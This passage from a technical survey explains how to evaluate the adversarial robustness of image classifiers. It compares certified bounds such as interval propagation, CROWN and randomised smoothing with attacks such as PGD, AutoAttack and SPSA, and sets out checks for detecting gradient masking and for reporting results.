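Interval bound propagation takes less computation. It computes a range for every unit, layer by layer. If the inputs to a layer have midpoints c and half-widths r, its weighted sums have midpoints Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where W holds the weights and b the constants. In the toy network, both ReLUs get the range 0 to 1, so the lower bound on the lead is 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. The proof fails even though the network is robust, because the method treats each range separately and ignores that the two ReLUs can't both reach 1 on the same input.

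Linear bounds can keep that connection. When l < 0 < u, a ReLU's output is at most u(x − l)/(u − l). This bound is (x + 1)/2 for one ReLU in the toy network and (1 − x)/2 for the other. The two bounds add up to 1 for every x, so the lead is at least 0.5 and the proof succeeds.

Both methods may overestimate the range of possible outputs but never underestimate it. A positive lower bound on the lead therefore proves that no attack can succeed, while a negative bound leaves open whether a successful attack exists.

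Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, compared three kinds of bounds on networks trained with interval bounds. CROWN and the convex adversarial polytope both use linear bounds. These are the shares of test images that each method proved robust, converted from error rates:

| Dataset and budget | Convex adversarial polytope | CROWN | Intervals |
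|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 91.10% | 92.95% | 94.17% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 2.23% | 34.74% | 89.32% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 37.06% | 39.17% | 41.25% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 8.56% | 17.32% | 26.66% |

CROWN's bounds are typically much tighter than interval bounds, but these networks had learned weights that suit interval bounds. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, CROWN alone gives a certified lower bound of 34.74% for a network whose true robust accuracy is at least 89.32%. A low certified figure is therefore weak evidence that a network is fragile.

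### An MNIST network with a narrow band

Croce and Hein's comparison of 49 models includes an MNIST network that Zhang and colleagues had trained to make its robustness provable. At ε = 0.3, its certified lower bound is 93.32% and AutoAttack left 93.96%. The true value lies in a band 0.64 points wide, which is 64 of the 10,000 test images. This makes it possible to say how far off each of the other figures was:

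| Source of the figure | Robust accuracy | Too high by (points) |
|---|---|---|
| FAB | 96.84% | 2.88 to 3.52 |
| Published figure | 96.38% | 2.42 to 3.06 |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 95.32% | 1.36 to 2.00 |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 94.88% | 0.92 to 1.56 |
| Square Attack | 93.97% | 0.01 to 0.65 |
| AutoAttack (all four) | 93.96% | 0 to 0.64 |

Square Attack came closest, as it usually did on MNIST, so the network's gradients are probably partly masked, even though the network is provably robust on more than 93% of the images.

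The published 96.38% may have been measured at a smaller ε rather than with a weak attack, though this is a guess. Zhang and colleagues' main results for similar networks show at most 93.95% under 200-step PGD at ε = 0.3, but up to 96.19% at ε = 0.2.

### Exact answers compared with PGD

Tjeng and colleagues ran PGD and their solver on the same networks. The solver found an adversarial example for every image on which PGD had succeeded, and for others that PGD had missed. In the table, "certified" training means training that minimises a proven upper bound on the loss. The accuracies are converted from error rates:

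| Network | ε | PGD | Solver's upper bound | Proved lower bound | PGD too high by (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional, certified | 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 95.62% | 0.27 |
| Same design, certified | 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 89.32% | 1.14 |
| Same design, certified | 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 74.21% | 3.09 |
| Same design, certified | 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 51.02% | 9.76 |
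| Same design, adversarial training | 0.1 | 95.90% | 95.79% | 92.79% | 0.11 to 3.11 |
| MNIST, fully connected, adversarial training | 0.1 | 90.97% | 90.26% | 90.26% | 0.71 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, certified | 2/255 | 51.77% | 50.16% | 49.80% | 1.61 to 1.97 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet, certified | 8/255 | 23.48% | 22.71% | 22.40% | 0.77 to 1.08 |

Where the upper and lower bounds agree, the true robust accuracy is known exactly. PGD's error on the first four networks grew from 0.27 to 9.76 percentage points as the perturbation budget ε rose. This is partly because larger budgets make more images vulnerable, but PGD also missed a larger share of the vulnerable images. Of the correctly classified images that an attack could make the network misclassify, it missed 11% at ε = 0.1 and 43% at ε = 0.4. The comparison doesn't vary PGD's settings, so it can't show how many of these misses extra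 steps or restarts would have prevented.

Tjeng and colleagues computed the smallest change that would fool the network on each image, then ran PGD once from a random start. PGD nearly always succeeded when that change was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the change approached ε. They had expected this, because an image with a nearby adversarial example probably has many others in the ε-ball, and more starting points that lead to one. When the nearest adversarial example is just inside the ball, such examples may occupy only a small part of it.

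They point out that a network could therefore look robust under PGD if training only moved its adversarial examples to just inside the edge of the budget. Testing at a slightly larger budget might expose such a network, because PGD would have more room to search around those examples.

### The nearest adversarial example

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) measured how much an attack overestimated the distance to the nearest adversarial example. They started from an adversarial example produced by Carlini and Wagner's attack, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that fools the network. They then used a solver called Reluplex to check whether a closer one existed, and repeated the check until they knew the smallest distance to within 0.001. The network was tiny, with three layers of 24 units, and classified MNIST digits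 with 97% accuracy. They ran 90 searches, one for each of the nine wrong classes for each of ten images.

In the ℓ∞ norm, Reluplex finished 38 searches on the network with ordinary training and 81 on a version with adversarial training. On both, the nearest adversarial example was on average about 12% closer than the one the attack found, and in many cases it was 30% or 40% closer. In the most extreme cases, gradient descent had started in the wrong direction and ended in a worse local minimum. A small step towards the nearest adversarial example corrected this, but random steps didn't help much, which suggests that random restarts would have missed some of these examples too.

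A 12% error in distance affects robust accuracy only for images whose nearest adversarial example is close to the budget. If the attack finds an adversarial example at 0.11 and the nearest is at 0.097, an evaluator testing at ε = 0.1 wrongly counts the image as robust. At ε = 0.2 the same error makes no difference. This agrees with where PGD failed in Tjeng and colleagues' tests.

The experiment also tested whether adversarial training had made the network more robust or had only weakened the attack. On the 35 searches that finished for both networks, the average distance to the nearest adversarial example rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. In seven of those searches the distance fell, by 12.8% on average. The attack's excess over the true distance was similar on both networks, at 12.3% on the ordinary one and 11.2% on the adversarially trained one. If training had only masked the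 gradients, the excess would have grown while the true distance stayed about the same. This is unusually direct evidence that adversarial training works, although it comes from ten images and a very small network.

### How wide the gap is on CIFAR-10

On networks trained for provability, the gap between accuracy under attack and proven accuracy can be small. Zhang and colleagues proved that a CIFAR-10 network had at least 33.06% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255. Its accuracy under 200-step PGD was 34.58%, so PGD overestimated its robust accuracy by at most 1.52 percentage points. But the network classified only 45.98% of unaltered images correctly. The network of Carmon and colleagues classifies 89.69% correctly and is probably more robust, with 59.53% accuracy under AutoAttack.

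On other networks the gap can be much wider, and much of it can come from the verifier. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) tested verifiers in the ℓ2 norm on 200 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Its own method came close to PGD's upper bound on nearly all the networks, while α-CROWN, a linear-bound method, proved far fewer images robust. One reason is that α-CROWN encloses rounded sets in boxes. The corners of a box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or about 55 times as far in 3,072 dimensions.

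Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, explain that SDP-CROWN's success depended on networks whose training had limited how quickly their outputs could change. SDP-CROWN uses axis-aligned ellipsoids instead of boxes. Each layer's weights tilt the ellipsoid, and the axis-aligned ellipsoid that encloses the tilted one can be far too wide. The new method keeps the tilted shape. On five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks without that special training, it raised verified accuracy in the ℓ2 norm by 17 to 57.5 points over the best earlier methods. Also splitting the problem into cases increased the gain to between 27 and 63.5 points.

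The newly certified images were already robust, so loose bounds accounted for at least 27 to 63.5 points of the gap between PGD and the older proofs on these networks. Treating the whole gap as PGD's error would have greatly exaggerated that error.

### Time, size and rounding

Exact verification is NP-hard, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes, so verifiers either approximate or need more computation. In the worst case, that computation grows exponentially with network size, according to *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026).

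Network size alone is a poor guide to how long verification takes, however. Tjeng and colleagues gave their solver 20 minutes per image. It ran out of time on 0.31% of images for a network with 107,496 ReLUs, but on 16.45% for one with 500. The smaller network's robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 could therefore be anywhere from 69.19% to 85.64%. Setting most of its smallest weights to zero barely changed its ordinary accuracy and narrowed the range to 81.74–84.97%, but those bounds apply to the altered network.

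Most direct measurements of PGD's error therefore come from networks that are small or trained to be easy to verify. The measured error ranges from a fraction of a point to almost ten points, but these measurements don't show how wrong PGD is on the large adversarially trained networks that lead the public rankings.

Rounding can make a proof fail for the deployed network, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the deployed network uses floating-point numbers. In single precision, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so subtracting 16,777,216 from the sum gives 0. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. Two computers that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore get different scores, and neither score has to match the exact one used in the proof. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) is about the difficulty of verifying deployed networks. Ordinary rounding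 errors are tiny, so they matter mainly when the proven lead is also tiny or when someone has built the network to exploit them.

### Randomised smoothing certifies a different classifier

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's layers. Given a classifier f, it defines a new classifier g, which returns the class that f most often chooses when random noise is added to the image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ and f chooses the top class with probability p > ½, then g gives the same answer everywhere within an ℓ2 distance of

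R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The guarantee holds because a small shift of the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the share of copies in any region can't change much. The proof doesn't require any knowledge of f, so it works for networks of any size.

The guarantee for the smoothed classifier g does not apply to f. Suppose an image is a single number, and f is right everywhere except in a band 0.001 wide at a distance of 0.1. With σ = 0.25, a noisy copy lands in the band about 0.15% of the time, so p ≈ 0.9985 and R ≈ 0.74. Averaging over the noise makes such a narrow band irrelevant to g, which is provably robust to changes of up to 0.74, but a change of 0.1 still fools f.

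Because p must be estimated from samples, the certificate holds only with a stated confidence. If f classifies all of 1,000 noisy copies correctly, then p is at least 0.9931 with 99.9% confidence, which gives R ≈ 0.62 at σ = 0.25. For a CIFAR-10 image, the largest ℓ∞ ball that fits inside an ℓ2 ball of that radius has a radius of less than 3/255.

A smoothing certificate therefore can't check a PGD result for f. It can only provide a lower bound to set against attacks on g.

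## Checking an attack and reporting several

For most networks nobody has a useful certified lower bound, so an evaluator has to judge whether an attack failed from the attack's own results. Carlini and colleagues compiled a checklist for this in their 2019 guide, and included each item because it would have exposed several broken evaluations they knew of. They also warn against relying on the list, because some completely ineffective defences probably satisfy every item and some of the strongest defences fail at least one.

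### More steps and other step sizes

The simplest check is to double the number of steps and see whether the attack succeeds on more images. If accuracy is 50% after 100 steps and 47% after 200, the attack had not converged at 100, and the evaluator should double again. The step size has to stay the same, or the longer run may cover no more distance than the shorter one.

Doubling the number of steps exposes attacks that stop too early. It would have shown that ten steps were too few to evaluate Pang and co-authors' ensemble, whose accuracy kept falling until about 250 steps. It would not have shown that the ensemble's true robust accuracy was zero, because accuracy under the same attack stayed at 10% beyond 250 steps.

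How many steps to run depends partly on the attacker. Carlini and colleagues argue that a threat model must not limit the attacker's method, and that hardly any realistic attacker could compute 100 steps but not 1,000. An attacker who wants to fool the model on a single image could run a million steps with the computation an evaluator may need to run PGD-100 on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. Carlini and colleagues cite work by Qian and Wegman in which white-box attacks needed a million steps.

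*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) tests a randomised defence on CIFAR-10 and reports that accuracy drops with every increase in the number of PGD steps. The paper takes this as a sign that the attack does not stall prematurely. That is a fair argument against the worst kind of masking, in which the gradients are zero and extra steps change nothing. But by the doubling test, the attack had not converged, so the accuracy reported for the largest number of steps is probably too high.

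Carlini and colleagues also recommend trying several step sizes and at least ten random starting points. If PGD does worse than a single-step attack, they suggest plotting the loss against the number of steps for one image. A loss that jumps up and down suggests the steps are too long. Carlini and colleagues don't mention the opposite problem, steps too short to cross the ball.

### Accuracy against the budget

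A plot of accuracy against ε allows two more checks. Accuracy should never rise as ε grows, and at a large enough ε it should fall to that of random guessing or below. At ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every image grey, so accuracy on ten equally common classes should be about 10% or lower.

Verma and Swami published such a curve for a defence based on error-correcting codes. The defence gives each class a codeword of zeros and ones, trains a separate network to predict each digit, and picks the class whose codeword is nearest to the predicted digits. If "cat" is 11100 and "dog" is 00111, an attacker who flips one digit of "cat" might get 11000, which is still closer to "cat". Accuracy was nearly 40% at ε = 0.5. Verma and Swami wrote that accuracy fell rapidly to near zero and called the curve "crucial evidence" of genuine robustness.

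Tramèr and colleagues took the same curve as a clear sign of gradient masking, since 40% is impossible at that budget. They found in the code that each network's output passed through a sigmoid, which maps it to between 0 and 1, then a logarithm, a softmax and, in the attack's loss, another logarithm. They suspected that rounding errors in these steps were ruining the gradients, though the steps would be harmless in exact arithmetic.

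They removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and replaced cross-entropy with a loss based on the difference between logits. At ε = 0.031 on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from the reported 57% to under 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes from five random starting points and counted an attack as successful if it succeeded at any of the 100 steps, which brought accuracy below 5%. The curve had shown that the original attack was failing, but they had to inspect the code to find out why.

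The same kind of check works in other norms, such as ℓ0, which counts changed pixels. Bafna and co-authors reported that a defence that compresses each image before classifying it had over 75% accuracy on MNIST with 55 changed pixels. Earlier research had found that changing 25 pixels can make people read a different digit, so Tramèr and colleagues considered the claim improbable. Their attack on the full defence had to change a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as the 15 reported for an undefended network.

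An evaluator has to apply the check for rises in accuracy to separate runs. Counting each adversarial example found at a small budget as a success at every larger one is correct, but the resulting accuracy curve can't rise, so it can't reveal a faulty search. *When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026), which tests variants of a quantum machine-learning model, requires the combined loss curve to be monotone, a check that can't fail. It also keeps the separate PGD runs, where the loss rose steadily with the budget in 35 of 40 cases. In the other five, the search sometimes did worse at a larger budget.

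Budget curves don't have to take much computation. An attack that looks for the smallest successful change to each image gives the whole curve at once, after the evaluator sorts the images by the size of that change. For PGD, Carlini and colleagues suggest a binary search over the budgets for each image. Finding the smallest successful budget among 15 then takes four runs instead of 15, provided that success at one budget implies success at every larger one.

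### Attacks that don't follow the model's gradients

A white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can, so gradient-based attacks should do at least as well as the rest. If another attack succeeds where PGD fails, PGD missed something. Carlini and colleagues recommend three kinds of comparison:

- Gradient-free attacks, which use the model's scores or only its final answer. Attacks that use only the answer are harder to mask by accident, but they can take over 100,000 queries per image.
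- Transfer attacks from a similar model, such as the same network without the defence. The adversarial examples should fool that model with high confidence, since they are then more likely to fool the other one too.
- Random search, with at least 10,000 noisy versions of each image.

Random search is the weakest of these. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in a billion. Transfer attacks are often weak too, as the k-Winners-Take-All case showed.

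A gradient-free attack exposed a large error in one of the models that Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, compared with neural networks. The model, a random feature classifier, passes an image through thousands of randomly chosen functions and adds up the results with learned weights. Yadav and colleagues attacked it with PGD and with SPSA, the gradient-free attack that Mosbach and colleagues had also used. These are the accuracies for a version with Laplacian features on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters:

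| Budget | PGD | SPSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.43% | 89.43% |
| 1/255 | 87.22% | 77.11% |
| 8/255 | 84.62% | 30.12% |
| 20/255 | 81.08% | 8.55% |
| 55/255 | 59.37% | 8.04% |

Under PGD, accuracy falls with each increase in budget, so checking for rises doesn't expose a problem. The curve ends at 55/255, well before the point where every image can become grey, so it doesn't show whether accuracy would fall to the level of random guessing. Only the comparison with SPSA shows that PGD overstates accuracy at 8/255 by at least 54 points. Yadav and colleagues attribute the masking to the Laplacian version's random frequencies, some of which are extremely high and would make the loss surface jagged.

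Yadav and colleagues conclude that gradients were not masked on the other models they checked, because SPSA was weaker than PGD on those models. This conclusion is less convincing, because their SPSA attack, which used 16 or 32 samples per gradient estimate, was often very weak. On another kernel model, at 40/255 on KMNIST, accuracy was 61.42% under SPSA and 13.52% under PGD. An attack 48 points weaker than PGD would not have revealed an error of 5 or 10 points in the PGD figure. The comparison is most useful when the evaluator has tuned the gradient-free attack and shown that it works on a similar model with ordinary gradients.

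### Defences that pass the checks

Athalye and colleagues had listed five signs of obfuscated gradients in 2018:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- Attacks with no limit on the budget don't always succeed.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss.
- A larger budget doesn't increase the success rate.

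They said that the signs might not cover every case, but others began to treat their absence as proof that a defence was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers that used the signs this way.

Their counterexample is Parametric Noise Injection, which adds random noise inside the network and learns during training how strong the noise should be. The defence's own paper reported none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues trained networks with and without the noise on 100 ImageNet classes at ε = 4/255. They attacked them using ten steps and five restarts, first with ordinary gradients and then with gradients averaged over 25 random draws:

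| Noise | No attack | PGD-10 | PGD-10, averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.12% | 50.94% | – |
| On weights, one strength per layer | 82.02% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| On weights, one strength per channel | 82.54% | 60.38% | 42.62% |
| On weights, one strength per weight | 79.76% | 63.40% | 48.00% |
| On layer outputs, one strength per layer | 82.08% | 55.12% | 42.64% |
| On layer outputs, one strength per channel | 81.92% | 55.92% | 43.34% |

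Every noisy network looks 4 to 12 points more robust than the one without noise under the ordinary attack, but is 3 to 8 points less robust under the attack with averaged gradients. The averaged attack used 25 times as many gradients, and a longer run with ordinary gradients might have closed part of the gap, since noise also averages out over many steps. Even then, PGD-10 would have overestimated the defence's robustness.

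Popovic and colleagues took the result of the five checks from the defence's own paper, so they don't show that their ImageNet networks would have passed all of them. Their own figures show only that PGD-10 was stronger than one-step FGSM. Such a defence could still pass, though. The noise weakened PGD without stopping it, so accuracy still falls with more steps and a larger budget. Noise also disturbs gradient-free attacks, which Carlini and colleagues say fail most often on randomised models. An evaluator therefore learns little from comparing gradient-based and gradient-free attacks when the model is randomised.

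*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* relies on that comparison for its randomised defence. Accuracy was 81.81% under Square Attack and 76.63% under the version of AutoAttack for randomised models, which the paper describes as the expected order when gradients are informative. The same order could also arise if the noise hampered Square Attack more than AutoAttack. The paper acknowledges that stronger adaptive attacks might lower accuracy further.

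The earlier paper *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020) uses three of the checks to argue that its defence does not mask gradients, but it applies the budget check loosely. It reports that accuracy decreases at larger budgets and follows a trend similar to that of feature scattering. The similarity is hardly reassuring, because feature scattering is the method behind Zhang and Wang's network, which did far worse under AutoAttack than its published accuracy suggested.

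Averaging gradients is not a sufficient check either, because the attack may be maximising the wrong loss. Roth and co-authors proposed a detector that rejects an image if adding noise changes the model's scores too much. They claimed it detected 71.4% of attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and their tests included PGD with averaged gradients. Tramèr and colleagues found no clear warning signs in the published results, but they noticed that PGD makes the model unusually confident in the wrong class, which makes the attack easier to detect. They changed each image until its logits matched those of an ordinary image from another class. The detector then detected 17% of attacks with one source of noise and 10% with ten. When they also averaged the gradients of this new loss, it detected none.

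Checks on very few images can miss masking too. In *When Normalization Selects the Sign*, a failed check rules out any claim of robustness for that result, which is a good rule to set in advance. The checks include comparisons with SPSA and a random perturbation, and an attack with 20 times the normal budget. All 50 results passed, but the paper checked only one preselected input per result. If PGD failed on a fifth of the inputs, checking one input would miss the problem four times out of five.

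### The worst case for each input

An evaluator who has run several attacks should combine them image by image. Let c(a, x) be 1 if the model still classifies image x correctly after attack a, and 0 if it doesn't. The combined robust accuracy is

mean over x of [ min over a of c(a, x) ]

An image therefore counts as robust only if every attack fails on it. Taking the lowest accuracy of any single attack reverses the order of the two operations:

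min over a of [ mean over x of c(a, x) ]

The second figure is never lower than the first, and it is often too high. Suppose attack A fools a model on images 1 to 4 out of ten, and attack B fools it on images 3 to 6. Each attack leaves 60% accuracy, so the second formula gives 60%. Together they fool the model on images 1 to 6, so the first formula gives 40%. Depending on the overlap, two such attacks could leave accuracy between 20% and 60%.

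Results for single images can also reveal gradient masking that the averages hide. Suppose A is PGD and B is a gradient-free attack. Their averages are equal, but PGD failed on images 5 and 6, where adversarial examples exist. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking whether such images have something in common.

Combining attacks also simplifies comparisons between defences. Suppose one defence keeps 50% accuracy under attack X and 30% under Y, while another keeps 40% under X and 45% under Y. An attacker can choose either attack, so the first defence's robust accuracy is at most 30% and the second's is at most 40%. Accuracy against both attacks combined may be lower still. Comparing the defences separately under each attack would therefore be misleading.

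Yadav and colleagues ran PGD and Auto-PGD and reported the lower of the two accuracies. Both attacks follow gradients of the cross-entropy, so they probably succeed on much the same images, and reporting the lower accuracy likely loses little precision. The loss would be larger for attacks as different as PGD and SPSA. *When Normalization Selects the Sign* also reports that PGD was the strongest attack in 3,198 cases and SPSA in 2. Such a count shows how much each attack contributed.

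### Randomised models

The per-image rule fails on a randomised model if any single error counts as a success, because a long enough test eventually produces an error by chance, as in the evaluations of diffusion purification. This can happen even without an attack. The randomised classifier that Tramèr and colleagues tested misclassified unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until the model made a mistake.

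An evaluator should instead estimate a probability. For each attacked image, p(a, x) is the share of fresh random draws on which the model is right, and the combined figure becomes

mean over x of [ min over a of p(a, x) ]

If the model is right on 70% of draws after attack A and 40% after attack B, the image contributes the lower value, 0.4, to robust accuracy. Clean accuracy also needs to be averaged over draws.

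Choosing the lowest of several noisy estimates biases the result downward. If ten attacks all leave a true probability of 0.5 and the evaluator tests each with 20 draws, the lowest of the ten estimates will average about 0.33. The evaluator can avoid this bias by choosing the strongest attack with one set of draws and measuring its effect with another.

Carlini and colleagues also suggest fixing the randomness to a single value and attacking the resulting deterministic model. If the attack still fails, something other than randomness is stopping it. Tramèr and colleagues used this check on the randomised classifier. On MNIST, each of their adversarial examples fooled it 90% of the time, and with fixed randomness the attack succeeded on every image. The 10% failure rate came from the model's unstable answers, not from a weakness in the attack.

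Some systems let an attacker try repeatedly. For these, the report should give the chance of at least one error in a stated number of tries, next to the clean model's chance of an error in the same number of tries.

### What to report

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* describes robust accuracy as a model's accuracy under PGD with a fixed number of steps. On that definition, a figure is incomplete without the attack's settings. A usable report for a deterministic model would contain the following:

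| Part of the report | What it is for | Computation per image |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Showing how much ordinary accuracy the defence gives up | 1 forward pass |
| Norm, ε, loss, steps, α and restarts | Letting others repeat the attack and check its range | None |
| Accuracy after each step, up to 200 | Finding attacks that stop too early | 200 pairs of passes |
| Accuracy at eight budgets, up to one where accuracy must collapse | Finding masking and lack of range | 800 pairs of passes |
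| One gradient-free attack | Finding masked gradients | Up to 5,000 forward passes |
| One adaptive attack | Finding weaknesses specific to the defence | Varies |
| Worst case for each image | Combining all the attacks | None, if the results are on file |

The step counts, the eight budgets and the 5,000 queries are examples. On 1,000 images, the two curves together take about as much computation as one PGD-100 run on the full CIFAR-10 test set. The gradient-free attack takes more computation, and averaging over 25 random draws multiplies the work of a gradient-based attack by 25. The adaptive attack usually takes the most effort because it needs an expert's time. Carlini and colleagues report that, in the 2018 study of nine defences, Athalye and co-authors spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as evaluating them. Developers who publish their code and trained models remove most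 of the rebuilding work.

Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting a few different attacks, each adapted to the defence, rather than a large table of similar ones. They also advise trying a new attack on a model that others have already broken, because an attack that fails on every model is not evidence that any of them is robust.

Recent papers follow parts of this advice. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites the checklist as its reason for using AutoAttack, which it runs at several budgets on 1,024 images. With that many images, the margin of error is about 3 points when accuracy is near 50%. The paper credits AutoAttack with automatic convergence checks, but AutoAttack only adjusts its step size within a fixed number of steps, so an evaluator still has to compare it with a longer run. The checklist also asks for adaptive attacks, which a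 fixed set of attacks like AutoAttack cannot supply.

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) uses PGD, two Auto-PGD attacks, a transfer attack and Square Attack. This range is sensible because the paper's title describes something close to gradient masking. The Square Attack results deserve the most attention, because Square Attack needs neither the model's gradients nor a similar model.

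Cutting the number of steps is acceptable if the report states how much this changes the measured accuracy. To save computation, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reduces AutoAttack's gradient runs from 100 steps to 40 and leaves out FAB. It states that its accuracies are about 0.5 points higher than those on RobustBench. Readers can therefore adjust the figures, at least for models like those on the leaderboard. The error could be much larger on a new model with masked gradients.

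Kang and Baek use PGD-10 as their main attack and repeat some tests with up to 100 steps and with Auto-PGD. This limits computation while still checking whether ten steps are enough. Their main attack has a step size of ε/4, so ten steps can cover 2.5ε, more than the width of the ball.

PGD-10 alone is adequate for monitoring a training run, because the developer is comparing a network with earlier versions of itself and a constant error of a few points does little harm. A sudden fall to near zero shows that training has gone wrong, and Wong and colleagues caught such collapses with only five steps. PGD-10 is also enough to disprove a robustness claim without a stronger attack, for example when a model claimed to have 50% accuracy under attack keeps only 3%.

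But monitoring with PGD-10 can miss a loss of robustness. In the unstable TRADES runs of Li and colleagues, accuracy under PGD-10 stayed high while the network became much less robust to other attacks. Running Square Attack on a few hundred images every few epochs would catch large errors like this. It would also help a developer choose which saved version of the network to keep, because selecting for the highest PGD-10 accuracy can favour a version that masks its gradients.
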